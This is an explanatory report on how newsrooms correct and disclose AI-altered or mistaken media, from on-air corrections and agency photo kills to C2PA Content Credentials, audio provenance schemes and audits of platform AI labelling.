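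The network had corrected errors on air before, when it was called MSNBC. Producers once illustrated a discussion of Richard Spencer, a former Navy secretary, with a photograph of the white supremacist of the same name, and the presenter, Joy Reid, corrected the error later in the same show (TheBlaze's *MSNBC host forced to issue major correction*). Stephanie Ruhle and Ali Velshi corrected a report that had confused Vladimir Putin with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi (Fox News' *MSNBC hosts forced to make on-air corrections to erroneous reporting*).

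The note left a public record that a swap had taken place, but it did not preserve the altered picture or show how it differed from the real one. Snopes published the two side by side, with a green tick on the genuine portrait and a red symbol on the altered one.

### Correcting on the air

Six weeks later, Fox News handled its own error more openly. On Saturday 7 March 2026, President Donald Trump wore a baseball cap at Dover Air Force Base during the return of six American soldiers' bodies. On Sunday morning, two Fox News programmes showed him without a hat, in footage from an earlier ceremony. The anchor Griff Jenkins issued a correction on air the same day, and the network apologised and explained that a staff member had pulled up archive footage by mistake (Bauder, 2026, *Fox News apologizes for showing old video of a hatless Donald Trump*).

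The error misled viewers about what they were seeing, much as an edit would, although nobody had altered the footage. Fox News corrected the error on air and explained what was wrong and how it had happened. But Bauder describes one on-air correction for two faulty broadcasts, and anyone who had switched off by then would have missed it. The explanation also did not satisfy some critics, who suggested, without evidence, that the network had chosen the old footage to make Trump look better.

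An on-air correction is no harder to make when AI caused the error. One America News, a far-right channel, illustrated a discussion of female military recruits with AI-generated images. CNN asked the channel whether its staff had made them. Hours later the host, Matt Gaetz, told viewers that the programme had used AI-generated images and apologised. MS NOW could have made a similar correction in the next edition of *Deadline: White House* in less than a minute.

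### Recalling a royal photograph

News agencies sell their pictures to other publishers, so they cannot correct a picture just by changing their own page. Instead, they issue a recall, known as a *photo kill*, withdrawing the picture and instructing clients to remove it from their systems.

At 9 a.m. on 10 March 2024, Kensington Palace released a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. She had not appeared in public since Christmas and had undergone abdominal surgery in January, and speculation about her health was intense. People soon noticed inconsistencies in the picture, including a sleeve that did not line up with Princess Charlotte's left hand. By early evening the Associated Press, Getty, Reuters and AFP had decided to withdraw it. By the end of the day the photograph had almost 50 million views on X, according to the Associated Press's *Why news organizations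 retracted the Princess of Wales photo* (2024).

The Associated Press told clients that "at closer inspection it appears that the source has manipulated the image" and that it would send no replacement. It asked them to remove the picture from every platform, "including social", as The Hill's *News agencies retract photo of Kate, Princess of Wales* reported. AFP told clients what to do but gave only an "editorial issue" as the reason. The British agency PA Media acted more slowly. It reported the concerns on Sunday, asked the palace for an explanation, and withdrew the picture on Monday after receiving none, according to Tobitt (2024), *Kate apologises after five news agencies withdraw manipulated family photo*.

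The recall was in some ways a better correction than MS NOW's note, because it went to every client that had received the picture and the Associated Press named the fault plainly. It was worse in that the agencies had no original to offer. Catherine apologised on Monday and said she sometimes experimented with editing, but the palace refused to release the unedited photograph, so nobody outside could say exactly what had changed. Hany Farid, the forensics expert, found signs of minor manipulation and no evidence of AI. The apology did little to calm speculation, and people began to ask which other royal photographs had been edited. According to *Kate Middleton photo fallout* (Kindelan, 2024), AFP's global news director, Phil Chetwynd, said that kills for manipulation were very rare and that the agency no longer regarded the palace as a trusted source.

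The agencies had no power over the copies on X or the palace's own accounts. A kill notice is also not sent to the public, so readers who saw the picture on a newspaper's site depended on that newspaper to explain why it was gone. Many of them probably heard about the withdrawal in this case because it became a major story. A recall of a less famous photograph would not get that publicity.

In 2011, Reuters sent its clients an advisory about a mistaken column but left the column unchanged on its own website for another couple of hours, so readers there were not told of the mistake. Reuters then decided that in future it would put a notice at the top of the article at the same time as it sent the advisory, and strike through the wrong passage, according to The Baron (2011).

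### How far the notice travels

Poynter's article is the best available measurement of whether agency corrections reach the sites that republish the stories. Its writer searched for other copies of the stories behind the 149 corrections that the Associated Press issued between 20 January and 19 February 2018. More than half of the stories remained uncorrected on other sites, including those of CBS News and the *Chicago Tribune*. In an earlier case, the agency had reported that a Ukrainian journalist, Volodymyr Volovodyuk, had been beaten to death. Six days later it announced that he had survived, but the first version stayed on the sites of *The Seattle Times*, ABC News and others. John Daniszewski, who oversaw standards at the agency, told Poynter that publications were responsible for passing corrections on.

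The count is old and covers only one month of written stories. Clients may well obey a kill notice more often than they update an article, since the agency is requesting a deletion, which suggests legal or reputational trouble. But the publishers in the search were professionals who had a working relationship with the agency and could replace a paragraph in minutes. Strangers who have saved a video to their phones have no such relationship and can't correct their copies as easily.

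Poynter suggested that agencies add code to their stories that would contact a central server and display a warning whenever a correction appeared. That could work for a video played in the publisher's own player. But if a viewer records the screen and uploads the result, the new file has no link to the publisher, and the viewer writes the caption.

Captions and labels do get lost this way, even when the first publisher was open about the edit. In April 2026 an AI-enhanced video of a suspected gunman at the White House Correspondents' Dinner spread on Facebook as "unedited raw security footage". The fact-checking site Lead Stories found in *Viral Clip Is NOT Real Raw Security Footage* (2026) that the enhancement had altered details, and the account that first published the video confirmed that it was not the original footage. In July Lead Stories (2026) traced a picture of Trump asleep at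 the dinner to a satirical video, apparently made by altering real footage. The satirist had marked the video "Made with AI" on YouTube, but a Facebook page shared a still from it without that label and with a caption that treated it as real.

An admission of AI editing can also be published separately from the picture. In November 2026 Olivia Reingold, a reporter for The Free Press, acknowledged on X that she had run a photograph through ChatGPT. The altered picture showed luxury items at Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed's election-night event and had gone viral, according to *'Most loyal' Bari Weiss soldier humiliated as AI-altered El-Sayed smear goes viral* (2026), a report from the left-leaning outlet Raw Story. People who had saved the picture did not receive her post with it.

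A note attached to the post itself does better, but it may arrive late. The AI-sharpened frame of Pretti's last moments passed 9 million views on X although it carried a community note, a comment that X users write and rate, according to NBC News' *AI-altered photos and videos of Minneapolis shootings blur reality*. That total includes people who saw the picture before the note appeared and people who scrolled past without reading the note. Neither that total nor Poynter's count of surviving copies measures how many people who saw the error also saw the correction. Researchers would have to follow the same viewers over time to find out.

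Captions can get lost when a recording is copied, so a publisher can put the correction in the recording itself. A line across the altered portrait, or a sentence the presenter speaks right after the mistake, survives a screen recording, although someone can still crop or cut it out. PBS advises posting a screenshot of the error, but if the error is a fake picture, the publisher should mark the screenshot too, because an unmarked copy would spread the fake further.

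### Replacing the file

A podcast publisher can replace an episode after release, because apps usually fetch it from an address the publisher controls. People who download the episode after the change hear the new version, while those who downloaded it earlier normally keep the old one. The app may not show either group that two versions exist.

Replacing audio in place can be good practice. NPR, the American public radio network, corrects significant errors in its audio archives, transcripts and website, and lists the corrections publicly, so a listener who remembers the old version can look up what changed. In September 2024, for example, it noted that an earlier version of a story on Elon Musk's Memphis supercomputer had wrongly described the Tennessee Valley Authority as a state facility rather than a federal one.

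AI makes it easy to replace words in a recording without publishing a correction notice. Suppose the host of an economics podcast says that unemployment is 7.4% when the figure is 4.7%. A listener points out the error a week later, after 8,000 people have downloaded the episode. The producer corrects the number in the transcript, a model generates "four point seven" in the host's voice, and the producer uploads the new file over the old one. The next 2,000 people to download the episode hear the right figure, but the first 8,000 still believe the wrong one. If any of them quotes it, the published episode will make it seem that they misheard. No newsroom seems to have been caught doing this, but few outsiders would have both versions to compare.

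Defenders of the silent patch have a reasonable case. The host meant to say 4.7%, agreed to the change and is speaking, more or less, in their own voice. Presenters have always re-recorded botched lines, and nobody calls the result a fake. Later listeners get the right figure, and a notice would expose them to a false one they never heard. On this view, the patch is like fixing a typo, which PBS lets its staff do without an announcement.

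The comparison with re-recording holds only before publication. Until the episode is out, nobody has relied on the wrong figure, so the host can fix it without owing anyone a correction, but after publication 8,000 people have relied on it. A wrong unemployment rate is also more serious than a typo. PBS requires a notice even for a misstated historical date, though the notice may go at the bottom of the article. The patch is a stealth edit because it changes published material without a correction notice, and it would still be one if the host had re-recorded the line in the studio.

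Failing to disclose the synthetic voice is a separate omission, because someone who hears the patched episode will assume that the host recorded those words. Generated speech may also be harder to notice than a line recorded on another day, when the room or the host's voice can sound different. An honest notice would therefore disclose both the error and the generated speech: "Correction, 3 June: an earlier version of this episode gave the unemployment rate as 7.4%. It is 4.7%. We replaced the figure at 12:40 with AI-generated speech in the host's voice." If the host re-recorded the line, the notice could end with that instead. Provenance metadata that lists each edit could keep a similar record in the file, but it would not reach the first 8,000 listeners. To reach them, the host would have to mention the mistake in the next episode.

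A spoken correction inside the old episode may be better still. Text can show a struck-out figure next to the right one. The nearest equivalent in sound is to leave "7.4%" in place and have the host say immediately afterwards that it was wrong and give the correct figure. This is clumsier to listen to than a seamless patch, but it preserves what the host said, and a clip of that passage is likely to include the correction.

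Using AI to correct a guest's mistake in a recording is harder to defend, even with a notice. The Associated Press's ban on altering a newsmaker's recorded words would rule it out. Tobitt's tracker records a similar case in print, in which *The New York Times* published a quotation from the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was really an AI-generated summary of his views. A synthetic correction in a guest's voice would also attribute unspoken words to them, and it would be more convincing because listeners would seem to hear the guest say them. If the mayor gives the wrong budget for the clinic in an interview, the host should supply the right figure and leave the recording alone, because the mayor's ignorance of the budget may be the story.

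## How does provenance metadata record an edit?

Provenance metadata records an edit in the media file itself, in a form that software can check. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and the metadata is publicly known as Content Credentials. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, lists Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the coalition's steering committee members. Version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA (2026) published in January, defines the parts of the record. *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (C2PA, 2026), a white paper from July, draws on version 2.4 and explains how to mark AI edits.

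### From the camera to the viewer

Suppose a news crew films the mayor with a camera that supports the standard. The camera's software writes statements about the file, called *assertions*. These might give the camera model, the time and the place, and one must contain a hash of the recording. A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file's exact contents, so changing even one bit gives a different code. The hash does not cover the part of the file that will hold the record, since a record cannot contain a hash of itself.

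The software then creates a *claim*, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The assertions, the claim and the signature together make up the *manifest*. If somebody later changed the time of filming, that assertion would no longer match its hash in the claim, and correcting the hash would invalidate the signature.

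The signer vouches only for the manifest's "created" assertions. The claim lists these separately from "gathered" assertions, which come from elsewhere, such as information that a person typed in. According to IPTC, C2PA's current rules let only hardware and software tools sign a manifest, so a publisher adds its name through a second signed statement called an identity assertion. The mayor's clip could therefore carry one signature from an editing program and another from the broadcaster.

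When an editor opens the clip in a program that supports the standard, the program starts a new manifest with a list of actions. The list must begin with "created" for a new file or "opened" for an existing one. Later entries record changes under names such as "edited" or "enhanced". The program also lists the camera's file as an *ingredient* and should copy the camera's manifest into the new file.

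The finished file then holds a chain of manifests, but a viewer's software can compare only the newest with the sound and picture, because the file no longer contains the camera's original recording. The older manifest still contains the hash of that recording, so if the broadcaster releases the original, anyone can confirm that it is the file the camera signed.

The viewer's software finds the newest manifest and checks its signature. It also checks the signer's certificate, a digital document that ties the key to its owner, against a list of approved issuers. C2PA (2025) compares this to the system that secures websites. The software then checks the time-stamp, which an outside service supplies to prove when the signature existed. Without one, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires. Finally, the software checks the assertions and the ingredients, and computes the recording's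 hash again. If the new hash matches the one in the manifest, nobody has altered the recording since the tool signed it.

### The record of a replaced word

In edit D, software resynthesises the word "clinic" because the mayor mispronounced it. Suppose the word runs from 8.2 to 8.7 seconds and the editor replaces it on 3 June. In plain words, the new manifest could contain the following.

| Part of the manifest | Contents |
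|---|---|
| Ingredient | The camera's original file, with the manifest that the camera signed |
| First action | Opened that file |
| Second action | Edited it on 3 June at 14:10, with the name and version of the editing program |
| AI marker on the second action (the field `digitalSourceType`) | A generative AI model corrected or enhanced existing material |
| Location of the second action (the field `changes`) | Soundtrack, 8.2 to 8.7 seconds |
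| Description | AI-generated speech replaces the word "clinic" |
| Hash | The code for the edited file |
| Signature | The editing program's, with a time-stamp |

The white paper gives a very similar audio example, in which AI replaced a vocal phrase between seconds 68 and 72. A video player could use the location to show a notice only during those seconds. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) notes that the AI marker can apply to each action separately, so one file can distinguish an original recording from a later AI edit. TikTok's label on the altered Brady Tkachuk video did not make this distinction.

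The precision of the record depends on the program that writes it. The white paper recommends giving the location of an edit but lets a program omit it, because some editing tools do not work on clearly defined regions. A codec-based tool rebuilds the whole soundtrack to change one word, so a manifest that listed only the half-second containing that word would record the change in wording but miss the changes to the rest of the signal. An accurate manifest would need a second entry covering the full soundtrack.

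The AI marker can also mislead. The standard has one value for material that a model made entirely and another for existing material that a model changed. Yet one of the white paper's examples uses the first value for an AI enhancement of an existing file. That value may be meant to describe only what the model produced, but an app that read only this field could present the mayor's interview as wholly synthetic.

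The standard works well for edit D because the change has a clear location in the file and the AI marker points to it. For edit E, which makes the mayor's calm voice sound angry, the same fields would show that a model had changed the sentence but not how. The standard lets a program store the instructions the editor gave the model. A viewer would learn more from "Make the mayor sound angry" than from the rest of the manifest, but storing instructions is optional, and the white paper warns that they may contain personal information.

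Edit F deletes "not", which an editor can do with an ordinary cut. The program would log the cut as a human edit, without an AI marker. If the editor then generated a few frames to hide the jump in the picture, those frames would carry the marker. An app that highlighted only AI edits would therefore flag the generated frames but not the deletion that reversed the mayor's meaning.

The free-text description could state exactly what changed. In one of the white paper's picture examples, the description mentions that the original showed a tree, which somebody had removed. A description of a speech edit could be just as short, such as "Deleted the word 'not'". But if the editor typed it, the C2PA specification would treat it as gathered information, which the program's signature does not certify. The broadcaster would have to vouch for it with its own identity assertion.

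### Finding a manifest that has come off

Many websites and apps discard metadata when they process a file, so the standard provides a way to recover a lost manifest. Before publication, the broadcaster's software stores a copy of the manifest in an online database. It also either adds a watermark containing an identification number to the sound or picture or computes a fingerprint of the recording, then links the number or fingerprint to the stored copy. If the file later loses its manifest, a checker can read the number or compute the fingerprint again and use it to find the copy.

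Unlike hashes, fingerprints are similar or identical for similar recordings. A fingerprint can therefore survive conversion to another format, but a match does not prove the file is unchanged, so the checker compares the file with the hash in the recovered manifest. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one its maker had signed. In all 20, either the attached manifest was valid and its hash matched, or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched.

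Recovery therefore works best when someone has removed the metadata but left the recording unchanged. If a platform also recompresses the file, the watermark may still lead to the manifest, but the hash will not match. Young and colleagues advise makers of checking tools to consider showing the public only high-confidence results, and to keep the rest for forensic investigators. A tool that followed this advice might show nothing to a viewer of the recompressed clip, even though it had found the right manifest.

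The caution is warranted because, as Young and colleagues note, a small change can alter a recording's meaning while leaving its fingerprint intact. A fingerprint of the mayor's interview might well still match after someone cut the word "not", and the checker would then retrieve the broadcaster's manifest for a clip in which the mayor admits to closing the clinic. That would help a reporter find the original, but a casual viewer might think the broadcaster had endorsed the forgery.

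IPTC notes that watermarks and fingerprints sometimes miss a match or produce a false one, so it suggests storing a thumbnail of the original for comparison. It also notes that most watermarking methods are secret, since people could reverse-engineer a published one, and that a checker has to query each registered company's system in turn. One proposal is to add a second, open watermark that identifies which company's system to query.

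### Why sound is awkward

A hash matches only one exact file. When a podcaster converts the broadcaster's recording to MP3, listeners may hear no difference, but the bytes change and the hash no longer matches. Pictures have the same problem, but people also often quote only part of a speech recording, and a four-second extract cannot match a hash of the whole interview.

The standard can record these changes if all the software used along the way supports it. The podcaster's software can log the conversion and sign a new manifest. A programme that quotes the mayor can list the interview as an ingredient, with the seconds it used. But listeners then have to trust the programme's account of what it quoted, because nothing in the original manifest lets them check a four-second excerpt by itself. For some video files, the standard can hash a recording in pieces, but those hashes stop matching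 after a conversion because they are computed from one encoded file.

Ono (2026), in *MERKLESPEECH*, proposes signing speech in short chunks so that each can be checked separately. The system, from February 2026, works in these steps:

1. The publisher's software splits the recording into two-second chunks and gives each a watermark containing the recording's identification number and the chunk's position.
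2. It computes a fingerprint of each watermarked chunk and hashes the fingerprint together with those two numbers.
3. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This structure is a *Merkle tree*, and the last hash is its root.
4. The publisher signs the root and puts the signed record in a public database.
5. To check a quotation, software reads a chunk's watermark, fetches the record, verifies the signature, computes the chunk's fingerprint again and tests whether it fits under the signed root.

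The tree saves space because a checker does not need every hash to test one chunk. A 32-second interview has 16 chunks, and four other hashes are enough to show that any one chunk belongs to the interview.

The system checks a chunk at two levels. A readable watermark and a valid signature identify the publisher and the recording. If the fingerprint also fits, the chunk matches what the publisher signed. Ono tested both levels on recordings of people reading aloud, using 695 unaltered chunks and 90 chunks for each kind of alteration.

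| What happened to the sound | Publisher identified | Matched the signed version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Mild clipping of the loudest peaks | 100% | 100% |
| Conversion to a lower sampling rate and back | 100% | 0% |
| Faint noise | 100% | 0% |
| Filtering to roughly the range of a telephone | 86% | 0% |
| Moderate noise | 61% | 0% |
| Heavy noise | 0% | 0% |
| Echo | 0% | 0% |

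Neither check wrongly accepted any of 1.5 million extracts of other speech, although many of those extracts overlapped. The software also located every inserted, removed or substituted passage. Ono acknowledges that it was bound to find them all, because every splice in the test fell exactly on the edge of a chunk.

A real quotation starts wherever the speaker starts a sentence, which may be partway through a two-second chunk. A four-second quotation that does so contains only one complete chunk, so the system could check only half of it. If somebody replaced only the word "clinic", the system should mark the two seconds around it as altered. But after a change of sampling rate, every chunk fails the stricter check, so the altered chunk can't be distinguished from the others. Ono treats this strictness as a design choice and suggests that a more tolerant fingerprint could survive ordinary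 processing but would miss some edits.

The tests leave out MP3 compression and neural codecs, the cases that matter most to broadcasters, although Ono cites earlier audits in which codecs were especially damaging to watermarks. Making the watermark survive noise also lowers sound quality. At the setting Ono calls nearly imperceptible, no chunk remained identifiable after moderate noise, while at the strongest setting 94% did. MerkleSpeech is a persuasive design for checking quotations, but its results are far from showing that a clip could still be checked after passing through a podcast app and a social network.

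### What a valid record leaves open

One principle in the C2PA specification is that the standard should establish only whether provenance data belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering, and should not judge whether the data is "good" or "bad". A valid manifest therefore does not show that what was recorded is true or that an edit was harmless. If the mayor was lying about the clinic, the camera's manifest would still be valid.

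It also does not show that every edit was logged. An editor might have cleaned up the sound in a program that does not support the standard before importing it into one that does. The second program would log the import but not the clean-up. People may also leave information out deliberately, because C2PA encourages software makers to let them control what the record includes. Someone filming in a dangerous place, for example, may need to leave out the location.

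The C2PA standard lets news publishers redact an assertion from an earlier manifest, provided that the new claim lists the redaction, so a viewer can see that something is missing. IPTC finds that many tools do not yet handle redaction well, so for now it recommends "clean slate stamping", in which a publisher removes all existing C2PA metadata and signs a new manifest with only the information it is willing to vouch for.

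That protects sources, but it also deletes the editing program's entry for edit D. Unless the broadcaster restores it, viewers will see a valid record from a trusted name with no sign that software generated the word "clinic". A newsroom that uses this method should copy every entry about generated speech or faces into the new manifest, which it can usually do without exposing a source.

Edits by platforms can also go unrecorded. If YouTube had altered a signed clip for Shorts, the old hash would have stopped matching, but viewers could not have known from that alone whether the platform had compressed the clip or redrawn a face. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms consider adding their own manifests when they transform uploads.

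*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that the C2PA standard may mislead people who depend on it too early, and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence. This is sound advice for anyone tempted to treat a valid manifest as proof, but it goes too far if it means that newsrooms should not sign their work, since a signed original gives them something to compare with a forgery.

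### Who decides which edits matter?

If a manifest logged every change, a material edit would be hard to find among the volume adjustments and colour corrections. Many people involved with provenance therefore want the record, or the app that displays it, to separate minor edits from material ones. Some phones apply AI touch-ups without the user realising, and if each of those triggered the same notice as a swapped face, viewers would soon learn to ignore the notice.

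The C2PA standard already makes a version of this distinction. It defines an "editorial transformation" as one that changes the intent or meaning of the content, and gives re-encoding and scaling as examples of non-editorial changes. But Young and colleagues at one point use "editorial" for minor touch-ups and "non-editorial" for material changes such as removing a person. This is the opposite of C2PA's usage, so software makers following different documents would classify the same edit in opposite ways.

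The opposing view is that tools should list the edits and let people judge. IPTC states that only viewers and readers, not software, can tell whether a change is malicious or innocent. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers where the edits are, with a thumbnail of the original where possible, so they can work out whether the meaning changed.

For the tool, the mayor's six edits support the second view. Neither the size of a change nor a comparison of transcripts reliably shows whether an edit is material, and a program cannot determine what the story is about. The names of the actions are no more reliable. For example, the standard's term for an AI improvement, "enhanced", would have been a natural entry for the sharpened frame of Alex Pretti.

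The editor knows the story and could choose the category instead, but an editor who meant to deceive would choose "minor", and an honest one might also choose it for the "um".

Few viewers will open a list of 40 actions to judge which edits matter, and Young and colleagues concede that a social media feed may have no room for the full record. Whoever designs the app must choose what appears first, so the designer, rather than the editing program, judges which edits are important. Viewers also need the original for comparison. A thumbnail shows what a picture used to look like, but sound has no equivalent, and a notice that seconds 8.2 to 8.7 changed is of little use to someone who cannot hear the original word.

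Editing tools should log every operation and where it was made, without rating the operation's importance. Display apps can then prioritize facts that software can record, such as generated speech, a generated face or a deleted word. The broadcaster, which knows the story and has the original, should add a sentence about what changed and, for any altered speech, the original audio.

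## How often does provenance reach the viewer?

A manifest can log the timing of an AI edit to within half a second, but viewers learn about the edit only if the record, or a label based on it, reaches their screens. The camera or editing program must write the record, the publisher's systems must leave it in the file, and the platform must read it and display a notice. By late 2026, many professional still cameras and a few video cameras could write records. The largest platforms read some of these records on upload and discarded most of them.

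### Cameras and phones

Still photography has the widest support. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign its pictures, according to the survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In July 2026, IPTC also listed professional models from Canon, Nikon and Sony. Canon offers signing on its EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II specifically to news organisations. The Leica and Nikon cameras use older versions of the standard, and Nikon suspended its signing service after a security flaw.

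Google built signing into the Pixel 10 phone in August 2025, according to Make Influence, a marketing company. Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds C2PA metadata to pictures that the user edits with AI.

Far fewer cameras sign video. Sony's PXW-Z300 became the first camcorder with C2PA support in 2025, and Sony has since extended video signing to some of its mirrorless and cinema cameras. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, a Japanese report on broadcasters' use of the standard, 小寺 (2026) points out that crews cannot shoot all their news material on these models. Broadcasters also rely on bystanders' footage, as they did after the shooting of Alex Pretti, and cannot control what those people film with.

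Apple chose a different design for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Its Apple Reference Image feature is opt-in, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). When a photographer uses Reference mode, the main camera's sensor signs the data from every pixel. The phone sends that data to Apple's servers, which develop it into a second picture that nobody can alter. The Photos app shows this reference beside the main picture so that people can compare the two (Apple, 2026).

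Apple says the feature addresses a weakness in C2PA. It argues that C2PA metadata is added after capture and that viewers cannot tell if someone has compromised a later link in the chain of edits. Apple's approach is more useful for edited photographs because viewers get the original instead of a description of the changes. A reference image of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest would have shown her calm face next to the White House's version with tears. Like a manifest, a reference image could not reveal a staged scene, as iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) notes. Apple describes the feature only for photographs, so it does nothing for a filmed interview or a podcast.

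### Editing software and AI generators

Adobe supports Content Credentials in its video editor, Premiere, and in Photoshop and Lightroom. According to 小寺, other video editing programs do not, including the specialist ones that many newsrooms use. A broadcaster that films an interview on a signing camera and then cuts it in one of those programs will normally lose the provenance record at the first edit.

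OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft put C2PA manifests into the material their generators produce. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) checked 17 pictures and videos that they had made with ten popular tools in September 2026. Eleven carried a C2PA manifest that a public checking tool could verify. Four had only unsigned metadata, which anyone can change, and the two from Luma had only a visible watermark.

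Those are large commercial services. Someone who runs an open speech-editing model such as VoiceCraft on their own computer can add a new word to a recording without creating any record of the edit, because a manifest exists only if the surrounding software writes one.

C2PA's conformance programme is supposed to make existing records more dependable. Companies submit a camera, app or signing service, and the programme vets it against the standard and security requirements. Approved products go on the C2PA Trust List, which checking software consults. Young and colleagues explain that the programme now sets security levels for certificates. An app could therefore show viewers whether a record came from well-protected hardware or less secure software, although the industry has not yet agreed on how to display this.

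Newsrooms have few signing products to choose from. IPTC knew of seven commercial ones that had passed the programme by July 2026. IPTC recommends that publishers add their own signed identity, but only one of the seven had built-in support for this.

A complete provenance chain is possible when one team controls all of it. The Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada made a video about IPTC's April 2026 summit in Toronto using Premiere and a Sony camera that signs its footage. It added a clip that Adobe's generator had made and signed, then signed the finished video as publisher. Anyone can inspect the chain in IPTC's checking tool.

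### Newsrooms

Membership figures make newsroom adoption look larger than it is. In February 2026 C2PA counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials. That count includes organisations of every kind and doesn't measure how many recordings carry a provenance record. IPTC's July list of working implementations includes only one broadcaster, France Télévisions, which signs its daily news programme as a single video file.

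IPTC also keeps the Verified News Publishers List, which checking software uses to confirm that a signature belongs to a real news organisation. Publishers apply with a short questionnaire about their output, and IPTC approves them without judging the quality or truth of their journalism. The certificate costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars or euros a year, though IPTC expects most of the expense to come from adding signing to the newsroom's production systems. The list doesn't show how much of its output each publisher signs. France Télévisions signs its news every day, but another publisher on the list could sign almost nothing.

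Publishers can also destroy their own provenance records, because their content management system or delivery network may strip metadata by default. IPTC says most delivery networks let publishers turn this off. A site that makes several sizes of one picture has to sign each of them.

In July, IPTC knew of successful trials for live video but no working service. In September, Reuters and Sony presented a way to carry C2PA metadata through editing and distribution almost live (Priestley, 2026, *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS*). The French agency AFP is building a trial system for signed news video with Dalet, a newsroom software supplier, and expects to finish it in the first quarter of 2027 (久遠, 2026, *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ*).

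Broadcasters compared their progress at a Tokyo summit hosted by the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union on 13 October 2026 (IPTC's *Media Provenance Summit Tokyo 2026*). According to 小寺's report, more of the photographs that reach broadcasters now carry C2PA records, and those records are proving usable. For video, a broadcaster would also need support in its archive system, video servers and encoders. The report recommends that broadcasters require C2PA support when they buy equipment and measure how many credentials survive their own workflow, which suggests that few of them know how many do.

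Japanese broadcasters cannot yet carry C2PA data in the over-the-air signal, so even a correctly signed programme reaches the television without its provenance record. Someone watching the mayor's interview through an aerial would have to find the same programme online to check its provenance. An on-screen caption is the only form of disclosure that works equally well for broadcast and online viewers.

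Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne Ukraine, has faced a stream of wartime fakes and decided to sign its genuine material so that people can tell the two apart. In 2026 it began a trial with photographs on its own website, where readers can open a "cr" mark to see a picture's origin. It plans to add audio and video later. A grant from BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two cameras that support the standard. Starting with photographs makes sense because they have the best tools, but it leaves recorded speech until last, even though the fakes that worry broadcasters in wartime are often videos.

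### What platforms keep and show

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave any notice, in a description that viewers had to click to open, and it said "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

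Later tests were larger and the results improved, but all of them used media that AI had made from scratch.

| Test | Platforms | Uploads | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 8 | 8 | 1, in the description only |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 5 | 516 | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | 5 | Over 200 | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 4 | 59 | 36 (61%) |

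Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found in its first audit that Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own AI generators. In Indicator's second audit, YouTube labelled about half the uploads and TikTok about a third. Labelling depended partly on which device the tester used to upload.

IPTC traced many of the March failures to mismatched formats. Meta's generator marked its pictures with a plain metadata field and no C2PA manifest. Instagram seemed to read that field but not C2PA, while LinkedIn did the opposite. Pinterest read both and recognised OpenAI's manifests, but could not interpret Google's more complex ones. Viewers could therefore see no disclosure even when a tool had recorded an edit correctly and the platform checked for such records.

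Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files on 21 September, except for the still pictures on YouTube, and checked for labels 24 hours later. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Instagram ranked first, after ranking last in the March audit. The two audits used different files and accounts, so the size of the change is uncertain, but results for any one platform go out of date within months.

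The researchers then downloaded as many of the posts as they could. Most of the original signals were gone, and those that remained were mainly the ones that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read, such as Google's SynthID watermark, which is part of the picture itself. TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file, both as ordinary metadata and as a C2PA record, and YouTube did so for some posts. These labels do not restore the editor's original list of changes. LinkedIn shows a "cr" mark on images and videos with valid credentials, and users can click it to see who signed them. However, IPTC found that the copy of the image LinkedIn displays has lost its metadata, so nobody can verify that copy independently. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms let users download the complete manifest, and California law will soon require large platforms to make some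 of this information available.

Records also disappear without any platform's involvement. When a tester for Indicator saved an AI video to a laptop and then uploaded it elsewhere, the metadata was lost. Cropping also removed it. Taking a screenshot or converting a file to another format usually removes the manifest too.

TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated by the time it joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to C2PA (2026). This total combines Content Credentials, watermarks and labels that creators added, so it does not measure how often a manifest led to the label.

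Labelling also looks worse in real feeds than in upload tests. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 of them by hand. Among posts found with keywords such as "war" and "police", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) carried platform labels. Their definition of a deepfake, drawn from EU guidance, covers altered footage as well as invented scenes. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. Some of their makers may have removed the metadata or used tools that never wrote any, and the upload tests were not designed to capture either case.

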